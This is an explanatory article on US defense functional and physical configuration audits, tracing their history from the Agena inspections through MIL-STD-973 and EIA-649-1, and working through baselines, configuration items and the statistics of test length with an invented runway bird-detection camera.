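# Functional and Physical Configuration Audits: Defense Practice and Its Limits for Trained Neural Networks

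## What the two audits check and where they came from

A configuration audit is a formal check that a complex product matches the documents describing it. US defense programs carry out two of them before the government accepts a product. In a functional configuration audit (FCA), auditors compare test and analysis records with the specification to see whether the product does what the buyer ordered. In a physical configuration audit (PCA), they check whether a finished unit matches its drawings, parts lists or code listings. The Air Force devised the forerunner of both audits in the early 1960s for missiles and space vehicles.

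Gemini Agena target vehicle 5001 was an unmanned rocket stage that Lockheed built in California so that Gemini astronauts could practice meeting and docking with another craft in orbit. An auditor checks whether such a vehicle does what the contract requires, such as firing its engines and responding to commands from the ground, and whether it matches its drawings, with the right parts in the right places. Passing one check doesn't guarantee passing the other. A vehicle can pass every test with a hand-fitted bracket that no drawing shows, and the factory will then build the next one from the drawings and deliver something that nobody has tested. A vehicle can also match its drawings exactly and still fall short of its required thrust because the design was poor.

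The clearest definitions are in the Department of Defense's military standard *Configuration Management* (MIL-STD-973, 1992). A product's configuration is its functional and physical characteristics, both as documented and as "ultimately achieved in a product". A configuration item is a piece of hardware or software that the government chooses to specify, control and audit as a unit. A baseline is an agreed description of an item at a point in time, and changing it requires formal approval. Of the three baselines, the functional baseline records what the system must do, the allocated baseline records what each item must do, and the product baseline records how each item is built.

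An FCA is a formal examination, before acceptance, of whether an item has met the requirements in its functional and allocated documentation. A PCA is a formal examination of the item "as built" against its technical documentation, to establish or verify the product baseline. A new product's baseline has to be established because the drawings show only what the contractor meant to build until someone compares them with a real unit.

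Both audits belong to configuration management, the wider discipline of keeping a product consistent with its requirements and documents throughout its life. Duncan and Lager (2014), in *Configuration Management Best Practices*, divide it into the five functions of EIA-649, the industry standard of which Lager was principal author:

- planning and management, which settles how much control a given product needs;
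- configuration identification, which selects the items and gives them and their documents unique identifiers;
- configuration change management, in which a board evaluates proposed changes and approves or rejects them;
- configuration status accounting, which reports the current state of every item and change;
- configuration verification and audit, where the FCA and PCA sit.

The audits depend on the other four configuration management functions. Without change records, for example, an auditor who finds a part that differs from the drawing cannot tell an approved modification from a mistake.

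### One inspection for both questions

Missile and space programs of the 1960s built small numbers of vehicles in a hurry and kept altering them in the factory, in storage and on the launch pad. NASA's *Part III (A)*, a section of the agency's day-by-day chronology of Project Gemini, has many examples from the spring and summer of 1965. Lockheed machined and realigned a rack on Agena 5002 to close a gap between the rack and the vehicle. Several pieces of equipment were removed from another Agena, then in storage, to be modified for Gemini. At Cape Kennedy, crews traced a fueling error to the flowmeters in a launch vehicle's second stage and replaced them.

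Each of these changes could have made the hardware differ from its drawings, though nothing in the chronology suggests that they went unrecorded. A vehicle has thousands of parts from many suppliers. A program that loses track of such changes cannot build an accurate second copy or order the right spare, and after a failure it cannot be sure what hardware it flew.

The Air Force's remedy was the First Article Configuration Inspection (FACI), a close examination of the first unit of a kind before the rest followed. NASA dates the procedure to June 1962. On 1 June 1964, Air Force Systems Command made it part of a complete system of specifications, change control and record keeping in its manual AFSCM 375-1. NASA first imposed configuration management on the Apollo program in May 1964, according to the *Apollo Configuration Management Manual* (1970).

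Agena 5001 went through its FACI at Lockheed's Sunnyvale plant from 10 to 26 May 1965. The team came from NASA, the Air Force's Space Systems Division, Lockheed, and Aerospace, a corporation that gave the Air Force technical advice. They reviewed all the vehicle's drawings, specifications, test procedures and reports, component and assembly log books, and qualification papers, and listed the discrepancies for Lockheed to correct. NASA describes the FACI as essentially an audit by the Air Force, with the contractor's support, to reconcile the design as released and later modified with the hardware as produced. It was also meant to fix the baseline to which Lockheed would build 5002 and every later vehicle of the same configuration.

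On 27 May the Space Systems Division found the vehicle "not acceptable" because the inspection had shown that it was not flightworthy as the contract required. Some equipment lacked only its final paperwork. More seriously, several major items had not completed qualification, the testing that proves a design fit for its use. These were the shroud, both propulsion systems, the command system and parts of the electrical power system. The Air Force still took delivery, on condition that Lockheed correct the deficiencies by dates attached to the acceptance form, and the vehicle left for Cape Kennedy by air the next day.

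Two patterns in this episode recur throughout the later history. First, an audit produces findings, and the buyer decides separately what to do about them, under the contract and with the schedule in mind. Second, the inspection came late. It was meant to settle how Lockheed should build Agena 5002, but the vehicle completed final assembly on 18 May, eight days before the inspection ended. When the Air Force accepted 5002 in July, the shroud, the propulsion systems and components of the power and command systems were still unqualified.

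The procedure also required a lot of paperwork. *AFSCM 375-1 in Retrospect* (Bashaw and Gardella, 1967) reviews the manual's first years at the Electronic Systems Division, the Air Force organization in Massachusetts that bought radars, command centers and computers. One program there had defined 115 separate items, nearly all of them prime equipment, and was committed to two design reviews and a FACI for each piece of prime equipment. The documents overwhelmed the project office's small staff, which reduced the load somewhat by grouping items into larger packages.

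### The split into two audits

By March 1971 the single inspection had become two audits. The Electronic Systems Division's *Guide for Technical Reviews and Audits* (1971) has separate chapters for the FCA and the PCA. The catalog record for *Systems management* (1971) shows that the Air Force replaced AFSCM 375-1 with a new manual, AFSCM 375-7, in the same month.

The guide's instructions show why the split makes sense: the two kinds of evidence become available at different times. An FCA can proceed in stages during development, on a prototype or preproduction unit, and ends when qualification testing ends. A PCA needs the first article off the production line so that someone can, for instance, check the number of transistors in the unit against the drawing. The Agena team had been addressing both questions in a single review. Its worst findings concerned qualification, which the 1971 scheme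 would have covered in the FCA.

The Air Force had been responsible for the FACI, with the contractor helping, but under the 1971 guide the contractor conducts the audits, normally at its own plant, and each side supplies a co-chairman. The government decides which audits it wants and writes them into the statement of work, the part of a contract that lists the tasks. The contractor has to do only what the contract specifies. The Electronic Systems Division cautioned that the government's acknowledgment of a completed audit does not approve the contents of the minutes or release the contractor from any requirement.

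Every later text in the series also depends on the contract. A contractor has to follow a military standard only when a contract calls for it. A handbook offers guidance, and a buyer cannot impose it as a requirement.

| Text | Issued | Standing toward a contractor |
|---|---|---|
| AFSCM 375-1 | June 1964 | Air Force manual, applied through each program's contract |
| Electronic Systems Division guide | March 1971 | Binds to the extent the contract specifies |
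| MIL-STD-1521, Revision B | June 1985 | Binds when the contract calls for it |
| MIL-STD-973 | April 1992 | Binds only in the paragraphs the contract names |
| MIL-HDBK-61 and 61A | 1997 and 2001 | Guidance |
| EIA-649 | 1998; Revision C, 2019 | Principles, which a buyer must first turn into requirements |
| MIL-STD-3046 | March 2013 | Interim standard; binds when the contract calls for it |
| EIA-649-1 and 1A | 2014 and 2020 | Written as requirements; binds as tailored in the contract |
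| MIL-HDBK-61B | 2020 | Guidance |

MIL-STD-1521 took over the guide's subject for the whole Air Force. The Monthly Catalog, which ends in 1976, lists the first issue as *Technical reviews and audits for systems, equipment, and computer programs*, so the standard dates from the first half of the 1970s. Revision A followed, and then Revision B on 4 June 1985. Revision B covered ten reviews and audits, adding a software specification review, a test readiness review and a production readiness review to the seven in the 1971 guide. According to the introduction reproduced in SE Goldmine's *MIL STD- Technical Reviews and Audits for Systems, Equipments, and Computer Software* (1986), the program manager chose among them.

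MIL-STD-973, dated 17 April 1992, combined configuration rules from several standards and covered all the services. Its detailed chapter on the FCA and PCA gave the contractor and the government separate duties. The standard applied only to the extent that the contract or tasking directive specified, and a contract invoking it had to identify the particular paragraphs and appendices. Its definition of "contractor" included government offices doing the same work, so a Navy depot modifying a missile could have the contractor's duties.

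### Acquisition reform

In June 1994 the department began to change how it bought things. Previously, it had cited military standards and required contractors to follow them. Under acquisition reform, according to the foreword of *MIL HDBK 61B (Draft)*, the government would ask contractors how they proposed to apply their own management practices and would judge their answers against industry standards. In most cases the government would control only performance requirements and leave design details to the contractor. It would base its oversight on the adequacy of the contractor's process "rather than on inspection of product".

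Under this policy, the government still controlled the performance requirements that an FCA tests an item against, but it would often leave the contractor to control the detailed design documents that a PCA inspects a unit against. The reformed process addressed this by dividing the audits by level. Under *MIL-HDBK-61A*, the 2001 edition of a handbook first published in 1997, the government normally audits what the prime contractor developed, at the prime contractor's plant. The prime contractor audits its subcontractors at their plants, and the government may attend. Audits can therefore cover lower-level specifications and documents that the government does not control.

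Meanwhile, the standards were being withdrawn. The Commerce Business Daily's *Military Specifications and Standards Proposed Cancellation* (1995) listed military standards that the organizations responsible for them proposed to cancel, and gave readers eight days from the issue date, 21 September, to object.

MIL-STD-1521B was cancelled in the same campaign. The cancellation notice, as reproduced in SE Goldmine's 1996 entry, states that the FCA and PCA requirements had moved into MIL-STD-973 and that everything else in the standard lapsed without replacement. SE Goldmine dates the notice 10 April 1996, while Intertek Inform's *Technical Reviews and Audits for Systems, Equipments, and Computer Software* (1985) gives the withdrawal date as 10 April 1995. The wording of the notice includes no date that would settle the difference. SE Goldmine's companion entry for the standard gets both its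 number and its year wrong, which is a reason to prefer 1995, though not proof. The difference matters little for the audits, because their requirements had already moved.

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1996 directed federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies, where industry and government agree on a text together. The Department of Defense also expected to save money by doing so. It adopted one such standard, EIA-649, on 1 February 1999 (EverySpec, *EIA-649, Adoption Notice*, 1999) and canceled MIL-STD-973 in 2000.

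MIL-STD-973 was officially canceled without replacement, although EIA-649 is often described as its replacement. In May 2011, the Defense Standardization Program's *Military Standards and Specifications Requiring Defense Standardization Council Approval* (2011) listed MIL-STD-973 and MIL-STD-1521 under "Canceled Without Replacement", with a separate heading for standards replaced by a non-government one. A cancellation notice directs defense personnel to stop using a document for procurement unless they obtain a waiver, according to the program's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Reinstating either standard required approval from the Defense Standardization Council, which oversees standards across the department.

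### The return of contract language

EIA-649 caused problems because it was meant to help buyers write requirements, not to serve as a set of requirements itself. Gurule and Christensen (2015), in *EIA-649-1 Configuration Management Requirements for Defense Contracts*, quote the foreword of its Revision B, which describes the standard as "not written as a requirements document, per se". Only some program offices wrote their own requirements from it, and Gurule and Christensen, who helped fix the problem, report that defense contracts applied the standard inconsistently.

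This is a practical problem for audits. A contract requirement normally uses the word "shall" to state, for example, which records the contractor must provide, by what date, and to whom. A principle such as "verify that the product conforms to its documentation" may be sound, but a contractor can follow it in many ways, some of which leave the government with no event to attend and no records to examine. If an auditor then asks for a drawing list that the contract doesn't require, the contractor can decline or quote a price.

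The Space and Missile Systems Center, which bought space systems for the Air Force, issued its own standard in September 2009 without waiting for the department to fix this. EverySpec's 2009 entry describes the standard, *Technical Reviews and Audits for Systems, Equipment, and Computer Software*, as an update of MIL-STD-1521B. Its foreword uses the older phrasing, presenting the standard as the government's "requirements and expectations for contractor performance".

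In 2010 the Air Force urged the Defense Standardization Council to reinstate several canceled standards, including MIL-STD-973. A working group from the services concluded in 2011 that no suitable standard met the department's requirements. The council agreed but did not return to the old model. As the 1996 act required, the department's standardization executive directed the department in March 2012 to first ask industry standards bodies whether they would modify their standards or write new ones.

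That would take time, so the Army got permission for a temporary standard, MIL-STD-3046. It came out on 6 March 2013, for use on contracts until the industry text was ready or two years had passed. The Navy led the group that wrote the industry text, which went to a committee of SAE International, the engineering society that now publishes EIA-649. According to Gurule and Christensen, the group worked through more than 3,750 comments from the department and industry. It also revised five forms, including those for proposing a change and requesting a variance, and 19 of the standard descriptions that tell a contractor what documents to deliver.

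The result, EIA-649-1, appeared in November 2014 and supplied the missing "shall" statements. It uses the terms "acquirer" and "supplier" in place of "government" and "contractor". The acquirer goes through a worksheet of all the requirements, picks those that suit the program and puts them in the contract. Like MIL-STD-973, the standard covers items developed wholly or partly with the buyer's money, and items that the buyer designates for reasons of integration, logistics support or interface control. The department had gone fourteen years without a permanent standard that could go straight into a contract. EIA-649-1 restored much of what the department had given up in 2000, in a text that industry had voted for.

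The reviews that had lapsed with MIL-STD-1521B were restored in a similar way. IEEE (2015), the institute's standard for technical reviews and audits on defense programs, sets entry, exit and success criteria for each review and audit, which acquirer and supplier can use as a basis for agreement. An international edition followed in 2019, and in February 2024 IEEE authorized a further project on the same subject.

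The configuration texts have also been updated, with EIA-649C in 2019 and both EIA-649-1A and MIL-HDBK-61B in 2020. The 2002 draft quoted above on acquisition reform can be mistaken for the 2020 handbook because it is also named MIL-HDBK-61B, but it describes the policy of the 1990s.

Department policy sits above all of these and directly binds government program managers, not contractors. An interim instruction of November 2013, quoted by Duncan and Lager, required program managers to use configuration management to control a product's attributes across its whole life. That duty reaches a contractor only through what the program manager writes into the contract. In 2020 the department put its engineering policy in a separate instruction, DoDI 5000.88.

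To confirm that an edition is still in force in late 2026, a program office has to look in ASSIST, the department's database of standards, and check whether a successor has replaced DoDI 5000.88. The date of issue does not show this. An older contract may also cite an older text. For the documents it referenced, for example, MIL-STD-973 applied the issues cited in the solicitation, so an auditor starts with the contract and the editions it names.

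## Choosing configuration items and fixing baselines

An auditor needs a defined object to examine and an approved description to compare it with. A program settles both well before the audit, when it divides the system into configuration items and sets baselines for them.

An invented example is a camera unit that warns an air base's control tower of birds near the runway. Its one hardware item is a camera and processor board in a single housing. Its one software item is a hand-written detection program that runs on the board, looks for birds in the camera's pictures and sends alarms to a display in the tower. The unit must detect at least 95% of birds at 1 km and raise at most one false alarm an hour. The tower already has the display, which came from a different contractor.

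### Dividing the system

A configuration item can be as large as a ship or as small as a round of ammunition. Under *MIL-HDBK-61A*, each item has its own documentation, change control and status records, and it goes through configuration audits unless it already has an established product baseline. Components below that level still have requirements, but the contractor controls them through its own procedures. The government becomes involved only when a change to a component affects a specification it has baselined. For example, the camera's lens need not be a configuration item, in which case the contractor can change lens suppliers as long as the camera still meets its specification.

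The contractor normally recommends the items, and a government team drawn from program management, engineering, logistics and configuration management decides. The handbook gives the team a checklist of sixteen questions. If most of the answers are yes, the team should consider making the component a separate item, and a single overriding yes may be enough. Seven of the questions show why the camera unit has two items:

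| Question | Camera and processor board | Detection program |
|---|---|---|
| Does it provide a critical capability, such as human safety? | Yes, because a bird strike can bring down an aircraft | Yes, for the same reason |
| Does it need a new or heavily modified design? | Yes, the board is new | Yes |
| Does it connect to an item under another contract? | Yes, by cable to the tower display | Yes, through the alarm message |
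| Might the government buy it separately? | Yes, as spare units | Yes, if a rival writes a better program |
| Does logistics support require it? | Yes, the base must replace failed units | Yes, the base must install corrected versions |
| Can someone test it independently? | Yes, with test targets | Yes, on recorded pictures |
| Can someone readily mark it as a separate item? | Yes, with a nameplate | Yes, with a version number in the code |

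Software is almost always a separate configuration item because it typically controls what the system does. Off-the-shelf products that a company developed with its own money are generally not configuration items, though the government may designate one as such if it has paid to modify it.

No rule fixes the number of items, but the handbook's general advice is "the fewer CIs, the better". Each item adds reviews, tests, audits and documents, and someone has to define its interfaces to other items. If the government divides the system too finely, it may understand the whole less well, because the description of each function is scattered across many specifications.

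The 1960s program chose 115 items because it would operate in a research setting where staff would keep removing, replacing and improving individual boxes, and the project office wanted to be able to buy each box again. Bashaw and Gardella report that it basically achieved this. But the paperwork overwhelmed the office, and the contractor had to write test plans and procedures for every item.

Having too few items causes different problems. If the camera unit were a single item, the contractor might not test the detection program formally until the hardware was ready. An air base that later wanted a better program from another company would have no separate specification to put out for bids.

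The choice also depends on who is buying. If the contractor orders the camera from a subcontractor, it may treat the camera as a configuration item in that subcontract, even though the government recognizes only the complete hardware item as one.

### The three baselines

Once a program has chosen its items, it approves descriptions of them in stages, from what the whole system must do down to how each item is built. These descriptions can be digital models, databases and files as well as paper documents, according to *Configuration Baselines* by Metcalf, Hallenbeck and colleagues.

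| Baseline | Main contents | Review that usually sets it | Who controls it | Audit that verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | System specification | System functional review | Government | FCA of the system |
| Allocated | A specification for each item, with interface documents | Preliminary design review | Government for specifications it issued or approved, contractor for the rest | FCA of each item |
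| Product | Drawings, parts lists, source code and acceptance tests | Critical design review, with the PCA to establish or confirm it | Government or contractor, depending on how the government buys and supports the item | PCA |

The functional baseline covers the system's performance, its connections to other systems, and how each characteristic will be verified. The allocated baseline is a set of baselines, one for each item, that divide the system's requirements among the items. The product baseline describes the item during production and service, including its physical design and the tests each new unit must pass before acceptance.

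Inspecting a finished item is sometimes not enough, because its properties depend largely on how it is made. For the solid propellant in a missile's motor, for example, the mixture and the curing process each have their own specification, and both belong to the product baseline.

The timing in the table is close to that in NASA's systems engineering handbook, although NASA sets its functional baseline at a review it calls the SDR. At a preliminary design review, the contractor presents an outline design that should meet the requirements. At a critical design review, it presents a detailed design that is ready to build. NASA typically sets the product baseline at the critical design review and adds a fourth, "as-deployed" baseline when the product is ready for operation.

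Defense practice gives the PCA a larger role. Under MIL-HDBK-61A, the Department of Defense's *Configuration Management Guidance* (2001), the contractor's drawings and code remain a "developmental configuration" while the design evolves. The contractor controls this configuration and can redesign, build prototypes and retest until the item meets its requirements. It should keep every version it releases and record why it released and replaced each one. For hardware, a PCA of a unit that represents the production design then fixes the design details and establishes the product baseline.

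For the camera unit, the three baselines contain the following:

- The functional baseline is a system specification. It sets the 95% detection rate, the limit of one false alarm an hour, the weather the unit must withstand, and the format of the alarm message to the tower display. For each requirement it names a test or analysis. To verify the detection rate, for example, observers beside a runway log birds at 1 km and compare their log with the unit's alarms.
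- The allocated baseline consists of two item specifications and an interface document describing how pictures pass from the camera to the program. The hardware must capture a usable picture of 98% of birds at 1 km. The program must detect 97% of the birds in usable pictures and raise at most one false alarm an hour.
- The product baseline contains the hardware drawings, the parts list and the acceptance tests for each unit. For the program, it contains the source code, the design description and the instructions for building the executable program from the code. It also includes both item specifications, so that anyone who buys the product again has the performance requirements as well as the design.

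The two detection figures in the allocated baseline come from the system requirement. If the program finds no birds in unusable pictures, the unit's detection rate is 0.98 × 0.97, or 95.06%, which leaves almost no margin. If the hardware captured usable pictures of only 96% of birds, the unit would detect about 93%, even if the program exactly met its specification. An FCA of the program alone would not reveal this shortfall.

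When baselines conflict, the functional baseline takes precedence over the allocated baseline, and the allocated baseline over the product baseline. If a camera captures too few usable pictures, the contractor therefore can't excuse the failure by showing that the camera matches its approved drawings.

### Performance and detail specifications

A performance specification gives the results a product must achieve, such as detecting 95% of birds at 1 km, and the criteria for verifying them. It leaves the design to the contractor, but can include the few physical dimensions that the product needs to fit its surroundings, such as the bolt pattern on the camera's mast. A detail specification prescribes some or all of the design, such as particular parts, materials or methods of construction. For the camera, it might require a specific lens and board layout.

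Under acquisition reform, the department preferred performance specifications because they let companies compete with different designs and adopt new technology. By 2001, a program generally needed a waiver to use a federal or military detail specification. Exceptions included nuclear reactors and repeat purchases of items that needed no major modification. The disadvantage of a performance specification is that two products can meet it and have no parts in common. A detail specification gives the buyer identical units, but it limits later purchases to one design and makes that design harder for the contractor to improve.

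This choice normally decides who runs the PCA, because it determines who controls the design documents. Under *MIL-HDBK-61A*, the contractor conducts the PCA of the first production units if the government buys to a performance specification, while the government conducts it if the purchase is to a detail specification. Even when the government does not plan to control the design, the contractor needs an internal PCA to establish a verified starting point for controlling production.

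Maintenance plans often determine which kind of specification the government needs. If the air base will send failed camera units back to the contractor, performance specifications are enough, and the contractor can keep control of the drawings. If the base's own technicians will replace processor boards and buy new ones from other makers, the government needs control of the board's drawings and parts list. If the contractor owns some of that information, the government has to decide whether to buy the rights, do without the data, develop its own or keep returning to the original contractor.

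Older contracts use different terms for the same choice. The Department of Defense's *Specification Practices* (MIL-STD-490A, 1985) sorts specifications into five lettered types. Type A covers systems and normally forms the functional baseline. Type B covers the development of individual items and forms the allocated baseline. Types C, D and E cover products, processes and materials, respectively, and belong to the product baseline. For major equipment, Type C has a "function" version and a "fabrication" version, which correspond roughly to performance and detail specifications. The government can accept brackets, work stands and other simple items without a performance test if they match their drawings.

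### Identifying documents, units and software

An audit record is useful only if it identifies exactly which unit the auditors examined and which documents they used. The Department of Defense identifies a document by its type, its number, and a code for the organization that produced it. A revision letter or date distinguishes one issue from the next. A specification may have reached revision G by the time the contractor first submits it for approval. The department warns programs not to ask for a new "initial" revision then, because that could break the link to the document's earlier history.

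A part number identifies a design, and a serial number identifies one physical unit. The contractor changes the part number when a new version is no longer interchangeable with the old one. It never changes a unit's serial number or gives the same number to another unit of that item. Suppose camera unit 0007 has part number 4410-1, and a technician fits a new connector that doesn't match the old cable. The unit becomes part 4410-2 but keeps serial number 0007, so its history stays under one serial number. For products such as ammunition, where numbering every piece is impractical, the maker gives one lot number to a group.

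Serial numbers also let a program specify which units contain a given part or change. If units 0001 to 0020 have the old connector and later units have the new one, a technician can order the right cable without opening the housing.

Different makers can use the same serial number, so the department also requires identifiers that are unique across all its suppliers. According to the Department of Defense (2007), a July 2003 memorandum made them mandatory in all solicitations from 1 January 2004. When a maker numbers units separately within each part number, the identifier combines an enterprise code, the original part number and the serial number.

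The contractor embeds a name or number and a version identifier in the software's source code and provides a way to display them on the installed system. Each release also has a version description document, which serves the same purpose as release records for hardware.

A program stored in a chip can be harder to identify from the outside. If one drawing covers both the chip and the program, one part number identifies the combination. In the camera unit, the program is a separate item, so the hardware markings stay the same when a technician loads a new version. An auditor can't tell from the nameplate which version is installed and must have the unit display it.

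### Mistakes that surface at the audits

An interface is the set of characteristics at the boundary between two items, such as the voltage and pin shape that a plug and an outlet must share. Suppose the camera unit's specification had omitted the alarm message. The detection program might report a bird's direction as an angle from the runway, while the tower display treated the same number as a compass bearing. Both products could pass their own FCAs, and the controllers would still look at the wrong part of the sky. Neither contractor would have broken its contract, so the government would probably pay for the correction.

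Programs prevent this with an interface control document that the specifications on both sides refer to. Engineers from both companies can agree on its contents, but the agreement must be legally binding because even well-meant technical agreements can break down when money is short. Two contractors with no contract between them may therefore need one covering the interface. Bashaw and Gardella found that the early Air Force standard format for a system specification did not adequately cover connections to other systems. The program office for BUIC III, an air defense system that had to work with some twenty others, added a section on these connections.

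A requirement with no verification method causes a dispute at the FCA. If the camera unit's specification gave the 95% figure but named no test, the contractor could present results for gulls on a clear afternoon when the government might have been expecting starlings at dusk. The dispute affects who pays, because under *MIL-HDBK-61A* the contractor must correct a shortfall against the baselined specification without a change to the contract. If a product meets its specification but not its users' needs, the remedy is usually a contract change or an engineering change proposal (ECP), a formal request to change a baselined item.

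A program can also set a baseline too late. Some Air Force programs in the 1960s began development before the government had approved the item specifications, so designers had no agreed requirements. Bashaw and Gardella's office wanted that baseline set as soon as possible after contract award, preferably within 30 days. The government was not to acknowledge that the preliminary design review was complete until the baseline was in place.

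Freezing a baseline too early also causes trouble. If the government took control of the camera's drawings after the first prototype, and the lens then fogged in cold weather, the contractor would need government approval for a new seal, and for a larger housing if the seal required one. If the schedule was tight, the contractor might build the next units with fixes the government had not yet approved. The PCA team would then be comparing those units with drawings of a camera the contractor no longer intended to make.

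## Carrying out a functional configuration audit

The auditors at an FCA spend most of their time reading, because the contractor has usually finished testing the item before the audit. Their main evidence comes from qualification tests on one or a few units. Acceptance tests, which the contractor repeats on every unit it delivers or on a sample from each lot, are usually shorter. For the camera unit, qualification might take weeks of counting birds beside a runway, while acceptance might take half an hour on a factory bench.

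The procedure changed little between 1971 and 2009. SMC's standard, which updates MIL-STD-1521B, repeats much of the wording of the Electronic Systems Division's guide. *MIL-HDBK-61A* adds detail on how the team records and resolves problems.

### Before the audit

The government must approve the baseline that contains the item's requirements before the audit. Otherwise the contractor and the auditors could use different versions of the specification. The contractor also submits a draft product specification, which describes the design it intends to build.

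| When | Who acts | What they provide |
|---|---|---|
| About 60 days before the audit | Contractor, in coordination with the government | Agenda |
| At least 30 days before | Contractor | Draft product specification |
| At least 20 days before | Contractor | List of items for audit, outstanding variances, and the names of its representatives |
| 5 working days before | Government | Names, organizations and security clearances of its participants |
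| Within 5 working days after | Contractor | Minutes |
| Within 10 working days of receiving the minutes | Government | Notice of any further action |

The 60-day target for the agenda comes from *MIL-HDBK-61A*, and the other periods come from the 1971 guide. SMC's update of MIL-STD-1521B calls for the same draft specification and lists before the audit but does not specify how many days in advance, so a program that needs fixed notice periods has to put them in the contract.

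The auditors need the list of variances to judge the test records fairly. Suppose the government has agreed to accept the first ten camera units with a heater that takes twelve minutes to clear frost, although the specification allows only ten minutes. An auditor without the list would report the heater as a failure instead of checking that it meets the twelve-minute limit and that only those ten units have it.

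The contractor brings its test plans, procedures and reports, along with the minutes of earlier audits. It also lists the tests the item passed with recorded data, the tests the item passed without detailed data, and the required tests not yet run. The auditors can recheck a result only if the contractor recorded the data.

The government chooses a team with expertise relevant to the item, which for the camera unit would include optics, software and airfield safety. NASA advises in its software handbook that auditors should have no direct responsibility for the product they audit. The contractor's test manager should attend because they can explain odd entries in the test log.

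One audit is enough for a product as small as the camera unit. For a very large system, the government and contractor can hold several smaller audits, each covering one functional area, followed by a summary FCA that reviews the remaining problems. On an aircraft, for example, they might audit navigation months before the defensive systems are ready. Early audits reveal problems while the engineers who ran the tests are still on the program. But a later design change can undermine evidence already accepted, so the summary audit has to look for such changes.

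### Choosing the unit to test

The prototype or preproduction unit that the contractor tests must represent the production design. If the contractor builds neither, the FCA uses the first production article.

How closely the unit must match depends on the requirement. Suppose the prototype camera has a machined aluminum housing and the production camera will have a molded plastic one. The prototype's results for the alarm message format still apply, but its results in extreme heat may not, because plastic expands more than aluminum and could move the lens out of focus. The contractor needs to list the differences between the two units and show, for each requirement they might affect, that the old result still holds or that a new test has replaced it.

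The auditors can't judge this unless they know what the test unit contained. They review a list of the contractor's drawings to make sure that the contractor documented the physical configuration of the unit that produced the data. SMC's standard also requires a check at the test readiness review before each formal test. The contractor's configuration management staff confirm the hardware and software versions of both the item under test and the test equipment. The test equipment matters because if a simulator fed pictures to the detection program more slowly than the real camera does, a program too slow for the runway could pass.

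With software, the contractor can test the same program it will deliver, and *MIL-HDBK-61A* notes that the version verified at the FCA normally becomes the production version. But if testers ran version 2.3 of the detection program on a fast desktop computer, their results would not show that it keeps up with the camera on the unit's own board. The results also would not show anything about version 2.4 unless someone examined what had changed.

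Seven years into development of the KC-46, an Air Force refueling tanker based on the 767 airliner, Boeing still had to install up-to-date, approved wiring, software and parts in its test aircraft before the Federal Aviation Administration and the Air Force could carry out their certification tests. *KC-46 Tanker Modernization* (2018), a report by GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, lists this configuration problem among the main risks to the schedule.

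The refueling pods under the wings had a similar documentation problem. Boeing and its supplier had underestimated how much drawing detail the aviation agency would need to certify that the parts conformed to the approved design. The supplier had spent four years negotiating with its own suppliers for the paperwork and still lacked some of it.

Meanwhile, Boeing was building production aircraft and expected to produce 49 of the planned 179 before developmental testing ended, compared with 19 in the original plan. It already had to rewire 18 finished aircraft and put new flooring and tires on six. As of January 2018, Boeing estimated that development would cost about $5.9 billion, roughly $1 billion above the contract's ceiling price, and it had to pay the excess. The contract had called for 18 fully capable aircraft by August 2017. By April 2018, Boeing's target for delivering them was October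 2018, and GAO projected May 2019.

The $1 billion covers all of the program's development problems, and GAO gives no separate figure for updating the test aircraft. The tests were for certification rather than an FCA, but an FCA team reviewing the data would also have needed assurance that the test aircraft matched the design Boeing meant to deliver.

### Tracing requirements to evidence

The main working document of an FCA is a matrix that connects each requirement to its evidence. Defense specifications conventionally put requirements in section 3 and the methods for verifying them in section 4. For each requirement, the matrix identifies the test plan, procedure and result, or the documents that record another kind of verification. An auditor should be able to trace from requirements to evidence to find requirements that nobody verified, and from tests back to requirements to find tests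 that verify nothing in the specification.

There are four methods of verification:

- **Test:** the contractor measures performance under controlled conditions, for example by counting how many birds the camera unit detects.
- **Demonstration:** someone operates the item to show that it can do a task, such as a technician replacing a failed unit.
- **Inspection:** someone examines the item or its documents, for instance to check the position of the bolt holes.
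- **Analysis:** engineers calculate or simulate a result, such as the force of a storm on the mast.

For the 95% detection requirement, an auditor would first check that the contractor used the method in section 4, then read the procedure to see whether it could verify the requirement. If the observers estimated distances by eye, for example, some of their birds may have been at 700 meters instead of 1 km. Next, the auditor would check the test log for departures from the approved procedure. Finally, the auditor would recount the hits and misses from the raw records and confirm which unit and software version produced them.

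A team can rarely do this for every line of a long specification. NASA describes audits as samplings that do not look at every record. The matrix should still cover every requirement, but the team can focus its rechecking on results that affect safety or passed by a narrow margin.

### Deciding how many trials are enough

A result of "95% detected" means little without the number of birds. Suppose the unit detects 57 out of 60, or 95%. A unit whose true detection rate was only 88% would do at least that well in about 6% of such tests. To avoid an argument at the audit, section 4 of the specification should state how many trials the contractor must run and how many birds the unit may miss.

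The simplest plan allows no misses. If a unit detects each bird with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the probability that it detects all *n* birds is *p*^*n*. Among units that fall short of 95%, those just below it are the most likely to pass by luck. The test therefore has to be long enough that even a 95% unit would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

0.95^*n* ≤ 0.05

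*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The contractor therefore needs 59 trials without a miss. With 58, the chance of passing by luck would be 5.1%. For any required rate *R* and confidence level *C*, the number of trials is ln(1 − *C*) / ln *R*, rounded up. The camera unit's two item specifications have higher required rates, so they need more trials: 99 for the program's 97% and 149 for the hardware's 98%.

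A test plan with 95% confidence will pass an inadequate unit no more than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that a unit that passed has a 95% chance of being adequate.

If the plan allows one miss, the probability of passing includes the chance of exactly one miss as well as the chance of none:

0.95^*n* + *n* × 0.05 × 0.95^(*n* − 1) ≤ 0.05

The smallest number of trials that satisfies this is 93. The contractor has to choose between the two plans before testing begins. If it plans 59 trials but extends the test to 93 when the unit misses one bird, a 95% unit's overall probability of passing rises to about 7.5%, because the unit can pass either with no misses in 59 trials or with one miss in 93.

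These plans protect the government, but they can fail a contractor's unit that meets the requirement. A unit with a true rate of 99% would pass the 59-trial test only 55% of the time and the 93-trial test 76% of the time. A camera unit whose hardware and program only just meet their own specifications would have an overall detection rate of 95.06%, which satisfies the requirement, but only about a 5% chance of detecting 59 birds in a row. The contractor needs to design for a much better rate than the specification requires, or negotiate a longer test that allows more misses.

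The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent. Fifty-nine pictures of the same gull do not count as 59 independent trials. Birds in a flock may not be independent either, because whatever hides one bird is likely to hide its neighbors. The sample of birds must also represent the conditions in the specification.

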